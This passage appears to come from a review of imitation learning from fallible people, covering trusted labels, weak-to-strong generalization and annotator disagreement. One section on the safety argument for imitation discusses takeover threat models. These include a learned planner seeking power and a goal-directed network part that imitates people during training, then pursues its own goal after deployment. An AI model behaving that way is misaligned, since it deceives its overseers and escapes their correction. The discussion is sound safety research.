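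Li and Cai prove a similar result for choosing how much weight to give each supervisor. With *m* supervisors and *n* trusted labels, the expected loss from imperfect weights is at most proportional to (*m* − 1)/*n* and does not grow with the complexity of the model being trained. Their proof covers only squared error and a restricted class of models, which excludes ordinary training of a whole neural network. The single check in LEOS-IL is an extreme case, because the method has already narrowed the possibilities to two.

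With trusted labels, a developer can also learn the errors each person tends to make. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, asked 34 people to correct the steering of a simulated car in twelve prerecorded drives. A path-planning program supplied the right steering at each moment. Some people turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and some reacted too late or too early. The researchers trained a network to predict the difference between each person's steering and the right steering, using a short list of numbers to represent the person's style. On a drive left out of training, subtracting the predicted errors improved the steering corrections by 63%.

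The method could work even if all 34 people turned the wheel too far, because the network compares their steering with the path planner's rather than with one another's. It assumes that people err in similar ways on different tasks, and the test drive took place in the same simulator as the other drives. It also assumes that there is one right route, so a driver who preferred a scenic road would appear to be making a mistake. Schrum and colleagues had not yet tested whether a car trained on the corrected steering would drive better.

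Trusted labels only help with the kinds of case they cover. Suppose 1% of the films have the faint shadow. A random sample of 100 films would miss all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a sample of 300 would miss them all about 5% of the time. Li and Cai derive the same pattern in general, where rare kinds of case keep their errors until one of them happens to get a trusted label. If the developer suspects where the problem is, checking those cases deliberately is much more efficient than sampling at random.

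The labels must also come from a source that does not share the error, so a panel of typical clinicians would not help with the overlooked knee problems mentioned earlier.

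## When the copier is less able or more able than the person

A perfect copy is as fallible as the person, but few copiers can match a person perfectly. A robot arm may be slower than a human hand, and a large language model may know more about a subject than the person whose answers it learns from. These differences change which mistakes the copy makes. They also affect one of the main arguments for building copies of people, that the copies would be safe.

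### The safety argument for imitation

In *Against mimicry*, an article on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so the user can be confident that it won't carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would do the same in its place. It will still make the user's mistakes, but people have long experience of living with human mistakes.

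*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends a similar claim about human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. A model that did both would be easy to distinguish from a person. An advanced imitation learner should imitate people well, so it probably wouldn't behave this way. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to be as competent as possible, whether or not its behaviour looks human. They think regulators should restrict systems that plan over the long term, and that regulators can safely treat imitation learners differently.

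This argument works only if the imitation is good. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) worries about what happens if it is slightly wrong. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict those decisions will probably learn to plan too, but it is unlikely to plan in exactly the same way. For example, a person might plan only a few weeks ahead, while the model might learn to plan with no time limit. Such a planner could find gaining power useful for almost any goal. Krueger is unsure how much this matters, because the imitation may be close enough for its errors to be harmless.

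Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would rule out an unlimited planner. Even people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper don't first try to take over the world to make sure they succeed. The model also has to explain all of the recorded behaviour at once, and it would be strangely complicated to say that people plan with human limits in most situations and without limits in a few.

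Krueger had already responded to a version of this reply in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion Cohen started. Krueger called it a very good argument but wasn't sure it settled the matter. A neural network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the limits on how people plan, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen's reply works for a model that already predicts people very well, so they disagree mostly about models that don't yet.

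Cohen and Hutter also consider a more deliberate kind of failure, in which a goal-directed part of the network could imitate people during training, so that training leaves it alone, and then pursue its own goal once people start using the model. They argue that during training this part would only approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the goal-directed part. They accept that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

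A participant in the online discussion raised another objection, which applies even to perfect copies. People may not behave safely in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case their copies won't either. This is a serious concern because one reason to build the copies is that they could run much faster than people and in very large numbers. No human has ever controlled humanity, but that is weak evidence of what people would do if they could run a million copies of themselves, because nobody has ever been able to. Cohen answered that human operators could keep control of the copies and give them ordinary tasks that people are happy to do. A copy would then have to be very unlike a person to organise a rebellion. That seems plausible, but it makes safety depend on keeping the copies in familiar situations as well as on copying people accurately.

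### A robot that can only stack blocks slowly

Christiano himself objects that machines and humans have very different abilities, so most realistic systems can't copy a person exactly in any complicated task. It is then unclear what the best imitation would be.

He imagines a human teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over in almost exactly the way the human does.

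One way to score an imitation is the probability that the robot and the human do the same thing in a given trial. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence from the robot to the human is

Σ *q*(*x*) ln( *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) ),

where *q*(*x*) is the robot's probability of outcome *x* and *p*(*x*) is the human's. A robot that always fails has a *q* of 1 for failure, where the human's *p* is 0.05, so its divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. A robot that always stacks slowly has a *q* of 1 for something the human never does, so we would have to divide by zero and the divergence is infinite.

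| | Fast success | Slow success | Failure | Chance of matching the human | Divergence from robot to human | Divergence from human to robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| Robot that always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 3.0 | infinite |
| Robot that always stacks slowly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | infinite | infinite |

By both measures, the best imitation is to fail every time. A judge who watches one trial and guesses whether the human or the robot did it would also do slightly worse with the failing robot, guessing correctly 97.5% of the time, compared with 100% for the slow robot.

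The last column reverses the roles of the human and the robot in the formula. Ordinary behavioural cloning uses this direction, since minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from the human to the model. Here it gives no reason to prefer either robot, because the human usually stacks the blocks quickly and neither robot ever does, which makes both values infinite.

The tie breaks if the robot manages a fast success once in a thousand attempts. If it fails the rest of the time, its average cross-entropy penalty is 6.56. If it divides the rest equally between failures and slow successes, the penalty rises to 6.60, and if it never fails, the penalty is infinite. Slow successes don't reduce the penalty because the human's record contains none. So a less able copier can end up almost always making a mistake that the person makes 5% of the time.

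The same thing could happen without a robot. Suppose a student solves a type of algebra problem with a clever trick 95% of the time and gives up the other 5%. A model that can't find the trick, but could solve the problem by checking every case, would match the student best by always giving up.

Cohen replied in the online discussion that an imitator can fail like this if it has too little data or approximates badly, but will otherwise learn to do everything a human can do that it is able to learn. That is true, but the robot's problem is with things it can't learn. Cohen also said that wanting the robot simply to complete the task amounts to wishing for a more capable kind of safe AI, which would be better than an imitator if someone could build it.

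A participant in the discussion raised another difficulty caused by limited ability. A model trained to predict a person has to use some of its capacity on the person's biases and quirks, since these affect the predictions as much as values and reasoning do. A system trained only to complete a task can ignore most of them. People might therefore be able to build powerful reinforcement learners before copies accurate enough to be useful and safe. Cohen replied that the copy only has to predict people in the situations where it will be used.

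### Giving up on exact imitation

The user wants the robot to succeed slowly, which the human never demonstrates. Christiano concludes that we can't guarantee the AI will do only what its user would do, and that we wouldn't want such a guarantee.

The most obvious alternative is to have the robot maximise a score. The score could depend on outcomes, as when a developer infers the person's goal and trains the robot to pursue it. Or a human rater could judge how well each action reproduces the behaviour the person intended. If the rater gives 10 points for a fast success, 8 for a slow one and 0 for a failure, the robot will stack the blocks slowly.

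Christiano thinks this response is sensible and the only one that researchers understand well. But it gives up much of what made imitation attractive. A robot that maximises a rater's score may do anything the rater would score highly, including things no person would do, such as gluing the blocks together if that looks good on camera. Inferring the goal instead brings back the problem of deciding which parts of the person's behaviour were mistakes. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument also no longer applies directly, because the developer is now training for competence as well as resemblance. Christiano would therefore still like to find a way to repair direct imitation.

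Changing the demonstrations partly fixes this. Christiano suggests thinking of the user as operating the AI by remote control, so that the user's actions have the same format as the AI's. If the human stacked the blocks with the robot's arm, the training data would contain slow successes that the robot could copy. But people are often bad at controlling robots by hand, so Christiano proposes letting another AI help, for example by handling basic movements while the human chooses where each block goes. The robot then imitates the human and the helper together, and may copy both their mistakes.

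### A student that outperforms its teacher

A copier can also be more able than the person it copies. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of the person. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model never saw the correct answers during this training, but it often ended up more accurate than the small one, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization.

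Researchers measure the improvement by the performance gap recovered. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 90% of the time if it trained on correct answers. If the student is right 75% of the time after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half of the gap, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) attribute the improvement to the two models knowing different things. They ask how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. For example, suppose that out of 100 questions, both models can answer 45 at the start, only the teacher can answer another 25, and only the student can answer another 15. If the student learns 20 of the teacher's 25 and keeps 10 of its own 15,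 it ends with 75 correct answers. If the teacher could already answer every question the student could, the student would have no knowledge of its own with which to correct the teacher.

The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments still copied some mistakes. They often agreed with the teacher on a larger share of questions than the teacher got right, so they must have shared some of its wrong answers. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that models trained on large amounts of text may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data.

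### Which errors the student inherits

A model can lose some of the errors of the person it copies and keep others. In an invented example, three radiologists estimate what percentage of the lung is affected in a large number of films, reading half the films in the morning and half in the afternoon. A separate model trains on each radiologist's estimates. The models see the films but not the time of day, and are otherwise able to learn the right answer. For each film, a model learns to predict the average of the estimates its radiologist would give in the morning and in the afternoon.

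| Radiologist | Morning error | Afternoon error | Radiologist's mean squared error | Misfit | Model's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +7 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| B | +5 | +5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| C | −6 | +6 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

Radiologist A's estimates are 3 points too high on average. The model of A copies that average error but not the variation around it, because it has no way to represent the time of day. The model of B copies all of B's errors, and the model of C copies none of C's. If the models could represent the time of day, they would copy all three radiologists' errors completely.

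The misfit is the mean squared difference between the model's answers and the radiologist's. In each row, subtracting it from the radiologist's error gives the model's error. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general form of this result:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

In other words, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it fails to match the teacher. In the proof, each pattern of answers the student could learn is like a point on a flat floor, and the teacher's labels are a point above it. Training takes the student to the nearest point on the floor, which is directly below the teacher. If the truth is also on the floor, the three points form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the formula.

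The result holds for squared error, provided that the student can represent the truth, that it finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels, and that any average of two patterns it can learn is also a pattern it can learn. The last condition holds if training adjusts only the final linear layer of a network. Disagreeing with the teacher isn't a benefit in itself, since a student that ignored its training would have a large misfit with the teacher's labels and learn nothing.

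Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a version that replaces the conditions about averages and representing the truth with an extra error term. This term disappears if the student's answers match the average of all the teachers that could have produced that student. That average still contains any error that all the teachers share. The analysis also suggests that students trained with cross-entropy improve more if their predictions are more confident.

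### Why an accurate teacher may not be the best one

In the example, A and B are equally accurate, but the model trained on A is much better than the one trained on B. C is the least accurate of the three, but the model trained on C is perfect, so a developer who chose the most accurate radiologist as the teacher would get a worse model.

Li and Cai proved in November 2026 that this problem is general. For squared error and students that learn in a linear way, someone who knows exactly how large the teachers' errors are and how they correlate may still be unable to tell whether the student will improve on them. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student has an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Numbers like these arise if the teacher's error has two parts, of 4 and 1, and the student's own limitations add 2. The student's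 error is 3 if it inherits only the small part and 6, worse than its teacher's, if it inherits only the large part. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data and leave open how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

A small experiment with a real network gave a similar result. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to make choices such as which department should handle a customer's message. With clean labels, it was right 86.9% of the time. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Replacing 20% with the wrong option that the model already tended to confuse with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single training run. The experiment also can't show whether the second kind of wrong label did more damage because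 the options were easy to confuse or because the labels always pointed to the same wrong option.

*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, gives a reason to expect the first explanation to matter. Random labeling errors usually leave the best available answer unchanged, but when the wrong labels fall on cases the model already gets wrong, further training reinforces its mistakes.

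But errors that suit the student aren't always worse than random ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared two equally accurate sets of labels, one generated by a language model and one with random errors. Llama models that saw the labelled examples in their prompts always did substantially better with the generated labels. The paper suggests this is because those labels were closer to the model's own understanding of the task. Perhaps consistent labels make the task clearer even when some are wrong, whereas random errors obscure it. The models were also prompted with the labels rather than trained further on them, so the labels had less opportunity to reinforce a mistake. In both results, the accuracy of the labels alone wasn't enough to predict what a student would learn from them.

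### What early stopping and regularization do

With unlimited data and training, a student that can represent all of its teacher's errors will copy them all. Early stopping means ending training before that happens. It works if the student learns the correct pattern faster than it learns the errors.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses this for simple two-layer networks. The teacher's answers are a sum of components that the student learns at different speeds. After training for time *t*, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψ*t*) of a component with speed ψ. If ψ is 1 for the correct pattern and 0.01 for an error, then at *t* = 5 the student has learned 99% of the correct pattern and only 5% of the error. By *t* = 500 it has learned 99% of the error too.

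They also show that the improvement has a limit. On a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, the student's error can't be lower than the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. If the teacher is too limited to learn the pattern at all, its error is close to 1, and so is the student's. The theorems are about formulas that approximate the networks' errors, though the formulas match simulations closely.

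Early stopping keeps a model from copying errors that are slow to learn, but these may not include the most harmful ones. If a radiologist grades every film one step too low, a model would probably learn that error early because it is so simple. The radiologist's correct judgement about a rare disease might be among the last things the model learns, so stopping early could leave it with the grading error but without that judgement.

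Knowing when to stop training is also hard. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding the peak required correct answers. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels recovered 10 points less than stopping at the peak.

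Regularization is a broader name for methods that discourage a model from fitting every detail of its training data. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training penalty that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the added term raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced agreement with the teacher mainly on questions the teacher got wrong. When the two models were similar in size, it helped less or did harm. It could also do harm when the teacher is right and the student is confidently wrong, for example if a model that shared most clinicians' blind spot about knee problems overruled the one doctor who had noticed them.

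A limited amount of data can have a similar effect. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove that a student can outperform a teacher with the same abilities and training method, even without early stopping, if it trains on the right number of the teacher's labels. With too few labels, the student doesn't learn enough of the correct pattern, and with too many it also learns the teacher's noise. Their proof is for linear models, but they cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues that found the same decline with too many labels. So collecting more of a person's answers can make a copy more faithful but less correct.

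### Whether human teachers are different

Weak-to-strong methods have improved quickly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chat responses people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents then recovered 0.97 after five more days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.75, trained the student on half of the examples, chosen partly because their labels fitted patterns the student had already learned.

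According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. It produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The agents could check their score after every attempt. Scoring required correct answers, so it would be unavailable to someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer.

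In all these experiments the teacher was a small model, and the student's earlier training had included few or none of that model's mistakes. It would have included many human mistakes, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, and so may easily copy human errors instead of using what they know. Their results may therefore overstate how well students would do with human teachers. The risk seems greatest for a demonstrator-conditioned model, because telling it whose answers to give makes that person's errors easier to represent.

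## When annotators disagree: error or legitimate difference

Suppose four annotators call an online comment harmless and a fifth calls it offensive. Methods that pool people's answers usually treat the fifth label as noise, because they assume each item has one correct label. But the fifth annotator may have read the comment carefully and found it offensive. A developer who wants to imitate this annotator without copying their errors needs to know which labels are errors and which are honest differences of view.

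### Two views of a minority label

One view is that a minority label is usually noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and attributes it to inattention, unclear guidelines and human error. The best argument for this view is that people often abandon a label once they are shown what they missed. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts judged texts for factual consistency and then reviewed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", where one expert had found a problem the other had missed. Crowd workers did much worse, with almost random agreement.

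The noise view is right for tasks like checking a summary against its source. A summary that gets a date wrong is inconsistent with the source, no matter how many readers miss the error.

On the other view, a minority label can be as good as the majority's. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that the annotators cannot all be right. On this view, people usually give their best judgement, and their labels differ because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is uncertain, opinions differ or several answers are correct.

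This view is right when a label describes the annotator's own reaction. If the question is "Does this comment offend you?", four people answering no doesn't make a fifth person's yes an error. Replacing that yes with the majority's answer would make the data less accurate.

Many tasks fall between these cases because their instructions don't make clear what the label describes. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) cites a finding by Sap and colleagues that politically conservative annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Those ratings may be accurate if the task is to report how a text strikes the annotator. But if the task is to judge whether the writer was abusive, an annotator who mistakes ordinary dialect for abuse is wrong, even if many others do the same.

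Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish five causes of annotation problems. The annotator may not have followed the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, or the item may contain too little information to decide. The answer may also depend on personal values, or the annotator may be the wrong kind of respondent, such as an AI answering a question about human preferences. All five can produce a label that doesn't match the expected one, but only the first is the annotator's mistake. The paper cites a study of annotation managers who treated widespread low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although the task itself was a more likely cause.

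### Letting annotators judge their own labels

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators decide which of their own labels were errors. The task was natural language inference, where an annotator reads two statements and says whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Four annotators labelled the same 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

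At least a month later, the same four annotators reviewed all the anonymized label-explanation pairs for each item, including their own. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error for an item if none of the annotators who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it.

In one item, the first statement was that "they" had made little effort to convert local people in Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence there. The second was that the Jesuit presence had helped to convert local people. All four annotators chose "contradiction", but one also chose "entailment" and gave an explanation about a speaker who does not understand something. That explanation seems to belong to a different item, and everyone later rejected it, including the person who wrote it.

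The annotators stood by 88.6% of their own pairs. Of the 878 different labels the items received, 129 (14.7%) counted as errors. Removing them reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation was not error by this definition. The error rate might be lower in an ordinary dataset, because the researchers drew their items from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed.

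Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested methods for finding the errors without asking the people who made them. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision is 100 if every error ranks above every legitimate label, and it falls as the two become more mixed.

| How the method ranks labels | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.7 | 14.7 |
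| By how improbable a small model finds them during training | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| By GPT-4's judgement of the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| By how few of 100 crowd workers chose them | 32.5 | 35 |
| By how few of the four annotators chose them | 40.8 | 42 |
| By the other annotators' judgements of the explanations | 46.5 | 47 |

Even the best ranking in the table would be a poor basis for cleaning the data. A developer who deleted the top 100 labels in that ranking would lose 53 legitimate ones and leave about 80 errors in place. Most of GPT-4's false alarms were on items with more than one valid label, so it mainly failed at telling errors from legitimate variation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better, but it had the annotators' explanations, which most datasets lack.

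Ranking labels by how few of the four annotators chose them, and using the small model to break ties, raised average precision slightly, to 50.4. A rare label is therefore some evidence of an error, but far from proof.

### Whether the later judgement should win

Treating a rejected label as an error assumes that the annotator's second judgement is better than the first. The second is better informed, because annotators can read everyone's explanations before making it. In one item, the first statement was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gave the price in cents, not dollars. Two others had explained that the highest price can't be inferred from the lowest. The annotator who had chosen "contradiction" later rejected it, which seems right, although two colleagues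 still found it reasonable.

But people can also make mistakes when they review their work. Suppose an annotator gives 1,000 labels, of which 100 are slips. On review, the annotator catches 90 of the slips but also wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 good labels, or 45. So one in three of the 135 rejected labels was right the first time. A third round could catch some of these, but Weber-Genzel and colleagues ran only two.

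Annotators also had an easier question to answer in the second round than in the first. They judged whether an explanation made sense, so they could accept a label that they would no longer choose themselves. And an annotator who misunderstands what "entailment" means will probably defend the same wrong labels a month later. Self-validation is therefore better at finding slips than systematic errors, which a model of that annotator is most likely to copy.

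### Splitting the variation into parts

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement, like a survey or a psychological test. Suppose that annotator *i* labels item *j* on occasion *t*. Their first model is

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

- μⱼ is the true label of the item.
- βⱼ is error due to the item. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" doesn't make clear which of the two can talk.
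- ρᵢ is error due to the annotator, such as someone without medical knowledge who keeps misjudging claims about vitamins.
- σᵢⱼₜ is error due to the context, such as tiredness or a noisy room.

Labels are categories and cannot be added up, so the sum represents a tendency to give the correct label. A further formula turns that tendency into a probability.

A model can allow for human label variation by replacing the single truth μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is annotator i's own stable interpretation of item j. Two people can then give different labels without either making an error.

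They applied this approach to the VariErr data using two definitions of an error: a label that differs from the consensus, and a label that the annotator later rejected.

| | Differs from the consensus | Rejected by its own annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of error on ambiguous items, compared with others | 9.05 times | 0.68 times |
| Spread between items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Spread between annotators | 0.30 | 1.19 |

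When an item is ambiguous, annotators are more likely to depart from the consensus but less likely to reject their own labels. The first result partly follows from the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous. As for the second, annotators have less reason to withdraw a label when several are defensible, because the one they chose is probably among them.

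The spreads are standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Under the second definition, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own labels, while annotators one standard deviation above and below reject about 21% and 2%. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators.

Another of their models suggests why the annotators differed so much. It predicts whether one annotator, acting as judge, will accept another's explanation. The judges varied a lot in how readily they accepted explanations (1.08), but the annotators they judged varied little in how often their work was accepted (0.13). So the annotator who rejected the most labels may have been the strictest judge, rather than the one who made the most mistakes. In that case, the errors in VariErr depend partly on how strict each annotator was.

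Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in VariErr mostly reflects stable differences between people, and that it is therefore better to think of each annotator as having their own truth. Their results only partly support this. By their own test, the variation between writers and between writer-judge pairs should be much larger than the variation between items, but the spreads were 0.13 for writers, 0.48 for pairs and 0.97 for items.

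They also caution that stable differences don't prove that several views are valid. Two annotators might regularly accept each other's labels because they share a bad shortcut, such as choosing "entailment" whenever the two statements have many words in common. Or the experts and the novices might each agree among themselves, and one group could just be wrong.

### Asking the same question twice

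Asking annotators the same question more than once helps separate a person's stable interpretation, δᵢⱼ, from a momentary slip, σᵢⱼₜ, which is impossible if each person labels each item only once. Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, and each departs from their own settled answer at random 10% of the time. Each would then repeat an earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they had the same settled answers, they would also agree with each other 82% of the time.

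Now suppose they agree only 66% of the time. If their settled answers differ on a share *d* of the questions, their agreement is 0.82(1 − *d*) + 0.18*d*, which equals 0.66 when *d* is 0.25. They really differ on a quarter of the questions, and slips account for the rest of their disagreement. Without the repeated answers, the 66% could equally come from two people who hold the same views but slip more often.

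Researchers rarely check whether annotators give the same item the same label when they see it again. Harvey and colleagues report that Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported this test-retest consistency. When Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who worked on annotation projects, very few had measured it, and one seemed not to know that anybody did.

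Asking annotators the same questions again cannot reveal systematic errors, and annotators who remember their earlier answers will seem more consistent than they are. Researchers have no agreed rule for how long to wait between rounds, and a long wait gives people time to change their minds for good reasons.

Low consistency doesn't always mean carelessness. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between rounds, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions.

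The expert had devised the categories, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the changes. In two of the myths, a later reading often put much the same functions in the same order but began them one step earlier or later. A careful reader might do this when unsure exactly where a quarrel turns into a negotiation. The study had only one reader, so others may behave differently.

### How models predict individual annotators

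Predicting one annotator's labels doesn't require identifying which are errors. Models usually distinguish annotators with a separate final layer or vector for each person, or with examples of the person's labels in the prompt.

Separate outputs work badly when each annotator gives few labels, because each final layer has little data to learn from. Zhang and Çöltekin compared designs on a hate speech dataset with more than 2,000 annotators, many of whom contributed only about 20 labels each. They measured F1, which is 1 when a model finds every "hate speech" label and raises no false alarms. A model with separate outputs scored 0.61. Their own model scored 0.73 by turning each annotator's age, politics, education and other traits into a vector, and learning to give similar vectors to people who labelled alike.

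The task is even harder when there are many possible labels. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) predicted how individual crowd workers would describe the link between two neighbouring sentences, such as cause or contrast. With five categories, predictions using annotator vectors were right 84% of the time, and those using separate outputs 34%. With 17 categories, these figures fell to 44% and 10%.

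In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted models with ten examples that an annotator had already labelled, chosen either for their similarity to the new item or to roughly match the annotator's usual mix of labels. The models picked up some individual habits. On a scale from −5 to 5 for whether two questions mean the same thing, one annotator gave 0 to many unrelated questions that other annotators rated below zero. The models did the same when imitating this annotator, but never predicted 0 for two others who rarely used it. The models could copy this habit whether it was a sensible reading of the scale or a misunderstanding of it.

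They were worse at anticipating unexpected readings of particular items, and often predicted that everyone would agree when an item looked simple. In one exchange, somebody recalled the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and someone replied, "How old are you?" More than half the annotators called the reply ironic, though nothing in its wording signals irony.

### What the LeWiDi competition found

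Ignatev and colleagues competed in LeWiDi-2025 (Learning With Disagreements), the contest for annotator models. The sarcasm example of Steve's "hi!" comes from the same contest. Leonardelli and colleagues report the results for predicting individual annotators. For sarcasm and paraphrase, the score is the average distance between the predicted answer and the annotator's answer, as a share of the scale. For the other two tasks, it is an error rate. Lower is better on all four.

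| Dataset | Number of annotators | Always predicting the most common label | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (scale from 1 to 6) | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony (yes or no) | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase (scale from −5 to 5) | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference (VariErr) | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

Models improved most on the two datasets with only four annotators, each of whom had labelled all 500 items. The best systems on those datasets also used the annotators' written explanations, so the number of labels per person may not be the main reason for the improvement. On irony, only the winning team did significantly better than a method that ignored the annotator.

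That team, Opt-ICL, put as many of an annotator's earlier labels into the prompt as it could. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference. Demographic traits may be useful mainly when the model has few of a person's labels, which could explain the apparent conflict with Zhang and Çöltekin's result. These traits can only help predict tendencies that similar people share, so they are unlikely to reveal an error peculiar to one person.

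The competition measured how faithfully models reproduced annotators' labels, not whether the labels were correct. For VariErr, the organisers used only the first-round labels, including those that the annotators later rejected, so a model that left out an annotator's mistakes would have lost points. All the annotators in the test also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the models would predict a new annotator.

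### Why careful dissent is hard to recognise

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual annotators on 46 datasets. The methods did worse on people who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error rose by about 2.5% of the square of the scale's range. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is an increase of 250, so a method that was typically 20 points off for an average annotator would be about 25 points off for someone who disagreed one standard deviation more (√(20² + 250)).

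Surprisingly, they found no significant relationship between how many labels a person had given and how well the methods predicted that person. They didn't test what happens when someone's labels are withheld, so this doesn't show that the labels are useless. Yung and colleagues similarly found that their model did about equally well on workers with many labels and workers with few. But with 17 categories, it was right 25% of the time for the workers who agreed least with the majority, compared with 44% for those who agreed most.

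One possible explanation is that these models learn mostly from what annotators have in common, so they miss unusual but consistent views. Another is that the unusual annotators are careless and nobody could predict them well. The two are hard to tell apart by how often an annotator disagrees with the others. In an invented example, two annotators answer yes-or-no questions and each differs from a unanimous majority 30% of the time, but the careful one always differs on the same kind of item, while the careless one differs at random.

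| | Careful annotator | Careless annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the majority | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy of a model that always predicts the majority's answer | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the best possible model | 100% | 70% |
| Repeats an earlier answer | 100% | 58% |

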